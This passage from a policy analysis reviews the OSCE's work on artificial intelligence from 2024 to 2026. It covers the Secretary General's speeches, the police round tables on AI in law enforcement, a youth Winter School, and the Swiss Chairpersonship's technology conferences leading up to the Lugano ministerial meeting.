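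Sinirlioğlu's idea for verification bears most directly on the Geneva argument. He conceded that counting no longer worked well even for conventional forces, so software is less of a special case than it first appears. But his proposed alternative, judging capability, is especially difficult for software. Inspectors can learn something about a brigade's readiness from its fuel, spare parts and training, but they would have to test a targeting program to find out how well it works, and its owner has good reason to refuse.

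The June speech also makes it less likely that the limits of his office kept Sinirlioğlu from making an AI proposal in Geneva. A Secretary General cannot table a draft decision, but in June he offered states five fairly specific suggestions as "possible directions for reflection". He could have done the same for AI, for example by suggesting that governments name contacts for incidents involving autonomous systems, as they already do for cyber incidents. He may have held back to avoid giving some government a concrete proposal to reject, but he has not said so.

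### Resilience and shared choices

Sinirlioğlu presented AI differently to the Council of Europe, a separate organization that works on human rights and democracy. Speaking to its Committee of Ministers in Chisinau on 15 May 2026, eight days after Geneva, he repeated that emerging technologies influence how information flows, how societies function and who holds power. He said AI was "accelerating these changes" (OSCE, *Remarks by the Secretary General*, 2026). His answer was resilience, which he explained as trust in institutions, in information and in democratic processes. He did not mention confidence-building measures in connection with AI.

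That answer is a better response to disinformation than the Geneva one. A voter who doubts a video needs a credible newspaper or election commission more than an exchange of military data. But the passage on technology and resilience is only a few sentences long, and he did not say what either organization should do about AI.

In Prague on 10 September 2026, Sinirlioğlu told the OSCE's Economic and Environmental Forum that the world was "at the dawn of a new technological revolution". He said its direction would depend on choices that no single "country, company, or institution" could make alone, so he called for dialogue, science-based diplomacy and a better ability to anticipate change. The OSCE (2026) does not quote him on AI specifically, but the Czech foreign minister, Petr Macinka, described AI as a source of both prosperity and new risks. Sinirlioğlu's mention of companies matters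 because private firms develop much of the technology, and the OSCE's commitments bind only governments. He had already called in Geneva for the private sector to be involved, but he did not say on either occasion what companies should commit to.

### The risks he names

In Geneva, Sinirlioğlu warned of misuse by criminals and terrorists, disinformation, exposed infrastructure and military escalation. He attributed these dangers to emerging technologies as a group and did not distinguish AI's contribution from that of drones or hacking tools. For example, he raised disinformation in a passage that also covers autonomous systems and cyber capabilities, and he did not mention AI-generated images or text. In his February remark about destructive potential, he named AI but did not explain how it could cause destruction.

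Sinirlioğlu did not discuss the loss of control over AI systems in his speeches in Vienna, Geneva or Chisinau in 2026. The term refers to a system that acts against the intentions of the people running it and that they cannot correct or stop. He came closest in Geneva, when he asked for best practices on human oversight, but he did not say what such oversight should guard against. Alena Kupchyna of the OSCE Secretariat had raised the idea of losing control in relation to weapons in 2020. At the Geneva conference, Cassis (2026), in *OSCE Conference ‘Anticipating technologies’*, recalled the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and its "machine that thinks — and decides" to suggest that artists had foreseen the present disorientation before politicians did.

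The omission matters for the argument from precedent. Confidence-building measures help a government understand what its neighbour intends, but they depend on the neighbour controlling its own forces. If an autonomous weapon does something its owner did not intend, the other government could not have foreseen it from the owner's earlier account of its plans, even if that account was honest. A direct line between the two governments could still help afterwards, because the owner could explain, before the other side fired back, that the attack was a malfunction.

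## What the Secretariat and the Swiss Chairpersonship did from late 2024

Most of the OSCE's visible work on AI since late 2024 has come from the Secretariat's police unit, which ran expert meetings, and from Switzerland, which made technology a theme of its year as Chair. There is no public evidence that a speech by Schmid or Sinirlioğlu prompted either effort. The police unit's meetings began before Sinirlioğlu took office, and Switzerland had been promoting its theme at the United Nations since 2024. By early December 2026, the work had produced several sets of recommendations but apparently no new mandate, staff or money.

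### The police round tables

The Strategic Police Matters Unit, which had helped to organize the 2019 meeting on AI, held four round tables in a year with police officers, policymakers, academics, companies and civil society groups. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which governments or companies favoured which ideas.

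| Date and place | Subject | What the experts discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 October 2024, Vienna | Crime analysis | AI and big data analytics; data quality, human rights and training |
| 11–12 March 2025, Farnborough, United Kingdom | Criminal investigations | New sources of evidence, forensic methods, legal gaps |
| 18–19 June 2025, Vienna | Contact with the public | Online outreach, policing in remote areas, crime reporting |
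| 8–9 October 2025, Vienna | Internal administration | Personnel management, planning and reporting |

The first meeting took place about seven weeks after Schmid left and six weeks before the states agreed on Sinirlioğlu. Staff may well have planned it while she was still in office, but the unit gave its own reason for the series. According to the OSCE's *The Use of New & Emerging Technologies for Crime Investigations* (2025), much of the debate about technology and crime had focused on misuse by criminals, and the unit wanted to look at what the police could gain.

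That paper summarizes the Farnborough meeting, which the unit organized with the British Home Office. It describes investigators using AI to process surveillance camera footage and large sets of intercepted messages between criminals in a fraction of the time that manual work would take. Some were also testing local AI agents trained on manuals, legislation or case files to advise investigators on technical questions. The paper predicted that large-scale use of AI in live investigations would remain limited for the foreseeable future because of concerns about the integrity of evidence. The rapid improvement of AI models since then does not in itself resolve those concerns or refute the forecast.

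The Farnborough paper also states that a person has to check the results for bias and that any large-scale use would need audit trails, which are records of how a system arrived at its output. Audit trails matter particularly in court, because a defendant can hardly challenge an AI result that nobody can reconstruct. The paper notes that no international legal or policy framework ensured such transparency.

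In June 2026 the unit drew the four discussions together in the OSCE's *Making Law Enforcement Fit for the Future*. Its main principle is that human oversight is "non-negotiable". AI may flag patterns, transcribe recordings and draft routine documents, but critical decisions in investigations, personnel matters and public communication must remain under meaningful human control. Police forces should consider human rights at every stage from a tool's design to its use. They should also start from a problem they need to solve, try a solution on a small scale and evaluate it before expanding. The paper adds that a simple technology sometimes works better than AI.

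In the paper, participants described managers who approved electronic reports without reading them, and staff who paid less attention to automated processes or to what an AI had written. Such managers are formally "in the loop" but provide no oversight, which is a good argument against relying too much on the paper's main principle of keeping people in the loop. The paper calls for workflows that involve people at critical decision points, but does not explain how to design them.

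Many police forces do not yet face these questions. The experts found that agencies often had incomplete records scattered across systems that could not exchange data, which makes AI tools unreliable. Some countries were still moving basic case management onto computers, while others had dedicated innovation units. Many states also applied pre-digital laws to electronic evidence, and police forces struggled to pay enough to recruit and keep technical specialists.

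The 2026 paper does not mention facial recognition or crime-forecasting software, although both were under discussion in 2019 and raise some of the hardest human rights questions in policing. A police chief could not determine from its general principles whether to use facial recognition at a demonstration.

The final chapter describes "potential" support that the OSCE would give at a state's request. The ideas include a collection of good practices, online courses on AI literacy, training for senior officers, and a regular forum for police, companies and researchers. The unit could also help to develop model frameworks for human rights impact assessments, in which a police force examines whose rights an AI tool could harm. These frameworks are probably the most useful item on the list, since they would turn the principles into something a force can apply. The chapter gives no costs or dates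 and names no country that has asked for help. The unit has a small budget and would presumably need outside money for most of this. According to a disclaimer, the paper's conclusions do not necessarily represent the official position of the OSCE or its participating States.

### The Winter School in Geneva

The Secretariat's second AI project, a Winter School on the risks and opportunities of AI, was much smaller. It held the school from 15 to 17 December 2025 with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the foundation that had published Nadibaidze's essay. The OSCE first gave the number of young participants as 23, then as 24 in a later report on the event. They came from the OSCE's Pool of Young Experts and from its partner countries, particularly those around the Mediterranean.

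The programme covered topics from the history of AI to its responsible use at work. Staff from ODIHR and the media freedom representative's office led sessions on freedom of thought and human rights, and the group visited CERN. In team exercises, participants drew up recommendations on involving young people in AI policy. One participant, Nikola Milicevic from Bosnia and Herzegovina, said that young people's voices mattered "not as decoration in public debates, but as equal partners".

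The Secretariat published the results in April 2026 as *Recommendations on human rights compliant and ethical use of AI*. The recommendations are the participants' own views, and the Secretariat's account of the school names no OSCE body that has to respond to them. The event seems to have grown out of the OSCE's existing work with young people and partner countries. Sinirlioğlu had been in office for a year by then, but he had left AI out of his main speeches that autumn, so those speeches are unlikely to have prompted the event.

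### A parliamentarian maps the work

In January 2026 Federica Onori, an Italian member of parliament and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence, tried to find out what the OSCE was doing about AI. The Assembly's president, Pere Joan Pons, created her role in September 2025 to co-ordinate debate among parliaments, follow the technology and propose policy guidelines, according to Decode39's *OSCE pushes for balanced AI governance*.

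Onori spent two days in Vienna mapping AI work across the organization, looking for ways to connect it and avoid duplication. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance* (2026) lists offices she visited, including the media freedom representative's office and the Secretariat's departments for conflict prevention, transnational threats, and economic and environmental work. She also met the Secretariat staff who deal with terrorism and with partner countries, the Swiss Chairpersonship, and Austrian researchers and companies. The list is incomplete and does not mention Sinirlioğlu.

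Onori had to go from office to office, which suggests that nobody in the OSCE had a full overview. The Assembly's announcement does not include the resulting map, but it reports that she and her hosts discussed, among other things, disinformation made with generative AI and possible joint events on AI in mediation and preventive diplomacy. Onori said that AI could be "a risk multiplier in conflict contexts" but, under proper governance, also a tool for confidence-building and early warning. Sinirlioğlu made the same connection between AI and confidence-building in Geneva more than three months later.

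### The Swiss priority and the Geneva conference

Switzerland called its priority "anticipating technologies". Anticipation here means studying a technology's possible effects on security before it is widely used, so that governments can prepare. The Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026) traces the idea to earlier Swiss diplomacy. In 2024, under Swiss leadership, the United Nations Security Council recognized for the first time that scientific developments are linked to international peace and security. Geneva is also home to the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), which specializes in bringing scientific foresight into diplomacy.

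The main event was the conference on 7 and 8 May 2026 at which Sinirlioğlu made his case for dialogue. More than 200 people attended, from 50 participating States and three partner countries. Only one of the four panels was specifically about AI. The others covered quantum computing, water and energy, and practical examples such as a "digital nose" that detects landmines. In the water and energy session, speakers presented machine learning as a way to map groundwater depth. Countries that share a river basin could use such maps to argue from the same data.

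The AI panel asked how the OSCE could use AI to prevent conflicts, mainly through early warning and conflict analysis. The speakers presented the Peace Navigator, an AI platform for designing, adapting and monitoring peace strategies. The Swiss summary includes no results from its use and no information on whether the OSCE plans to adopt it. The experts argued that AI can process large amounts of security data, but that its use must be transparent and respect human rights. They also said it could not replace human responsibility for keeping the peace.

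Better analysis could help the OSCE notice a local dispute that its staff might otherwise miss. It would help less with the conflicts that have damaged the organization most. In the months before February 2022, governments and newspapers openly discussed the Russian troops massing near Ukraine, so the OSCE already had warning, but software could not have made Russia agree to a joint response.

The conference ended with ten recommendations, five for the participating States and five for the OSCE's "executive structures", meaning the Secretariat, institutions such as ODIHR, and the field offices. States should build their own capacity for foresight, talk more with scientists and companies, and develop a coherent OSCE approach to emerging technologies. The executive structures should include foresight and scientific expertise more systematically in early warning, and use the OSCE's role as a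 convener to strengthen confidence-building. Two of the ten recommendations promote Geneva's institutions.

The most demanding recommendation is to "develop dedicated OSCE capacities on emerging technologies" across all three dimensions, including data analysis and foresight. This would require staff and money, whereas the OSCE could follow most of the others by holding more meetings. The text does not specify how many staff would be needed, where they would work or who would pay for them. The recommendations appear in a summary by the Chair, so the states have not adopted them and the Secretariat cannot treat them as a mandate.

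Sinirlioğlu asked the conference to make foresight an integral part of the organization's work, and the first recommendation to the executive structures is nearly the same. Of his requests, this one most closely matches an OSCE result. But Switzerland had already chosen anticipation as its theme, so he may have just been supporting his hosts. His more specific suggestion, an exchange of best practices on human oversight, is not among the ten recommendations.

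At least one government endorsed the general idea at the conference, which was held at a physics laboratory. In *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference*, Britain's technology envoy, Sarah Spencer, supported dialogue on new technologies through the OSCE. She also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The forum in Prague

Switzerland brought its theme to the Economic and Environmental Forum, the main yearly series of meetings in the OSCE's economic and environmental dimension. According to the OSCE (2026), the Secretariat's economic and environmental office organized the concluding meeting in Prague on 10 and 11 September under Swiss guidance, with five working sessions on anticipating technologies and science-based diplomacy. A preparatory meeting in Vienna had ended two days earlier. Participants discussed how to bring scientific expertise into decisions and how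 new technologies affect water, energy and economic governance.

Unlike the Geneva conference, the forum needed the states' agreement. According to the OSCE, the Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, told the opening session that this agreement showed some common ground had survived. That is a fair point, since Russia had blocked the 2023 forum. But the states agreed only to discuss the subject. The forum identifies needs, shares good practices and encourages political will, but does not adopt commitments. Cassis told the participants that "we must anchor this approach in the OSCE". To do that formally, Switzerland needed a decision by the states, whose foreign ministers were due to meet in Lugano three months later.

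Sinirlioğlu spoke in Prague too, but Switzerland had set the theme long before, and the forum built on its Geneva conference.

### The outcome in Lugano

The Ministerial Council met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a decision on technology. But the Swiss Chairpersonship initiated a joint statement on the security consequences of new technologies, according to *Ministarski sastanak OSCE-a u Švicarskoj završen pozivom na očuvanje sposobnosti djelovanja organizacije* (2026), a report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna. Two other Swiss-initiated statements covered managing risks during conflicts and preventing torture.

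The local press described the result differently. Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) lists the same three subjects among the "accordi" (agreements), but Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no diplomatic progress. The most likely explanation is that a group of governments supported the statements without the consensus that a ministerial decision requires. A joint statement commits at most the governments that join it. Neither Federalna nor Ticinonews names those governments, so it is unclear whether Russia or the United States supported the text. Neither outlet mentions staff or funding for work on technology.

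Money for a new technology team would be hard to find in the regular budget. The 2027 budget keeps the 2026 savings, and Sinirlioğlu said difficult measures such as a temporary pay freeze had helped make the budget possible, according to Ticinonews' *Cassis* (2026). The published 2027 figures are not broken down by programme, so the budget could include a post or two for technology. There is no public sign that a post has been created for any of the ten Geneva recommendations, or that a government has offered to pay for one.

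The ministers also failed to agree on who would chair the OSCE in 2027. Six countries had offered, including Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway, which had done so openly, but none had everyone's support. Fasel warned that without a Chair there would be no meetings and no decisions, and asked the states to choose one before the end of the year. Talks were to continue in Vienna. The Swiss priority on technology ends with the Swiss term on 31 December, and no successor has yet been chosen to take it over.
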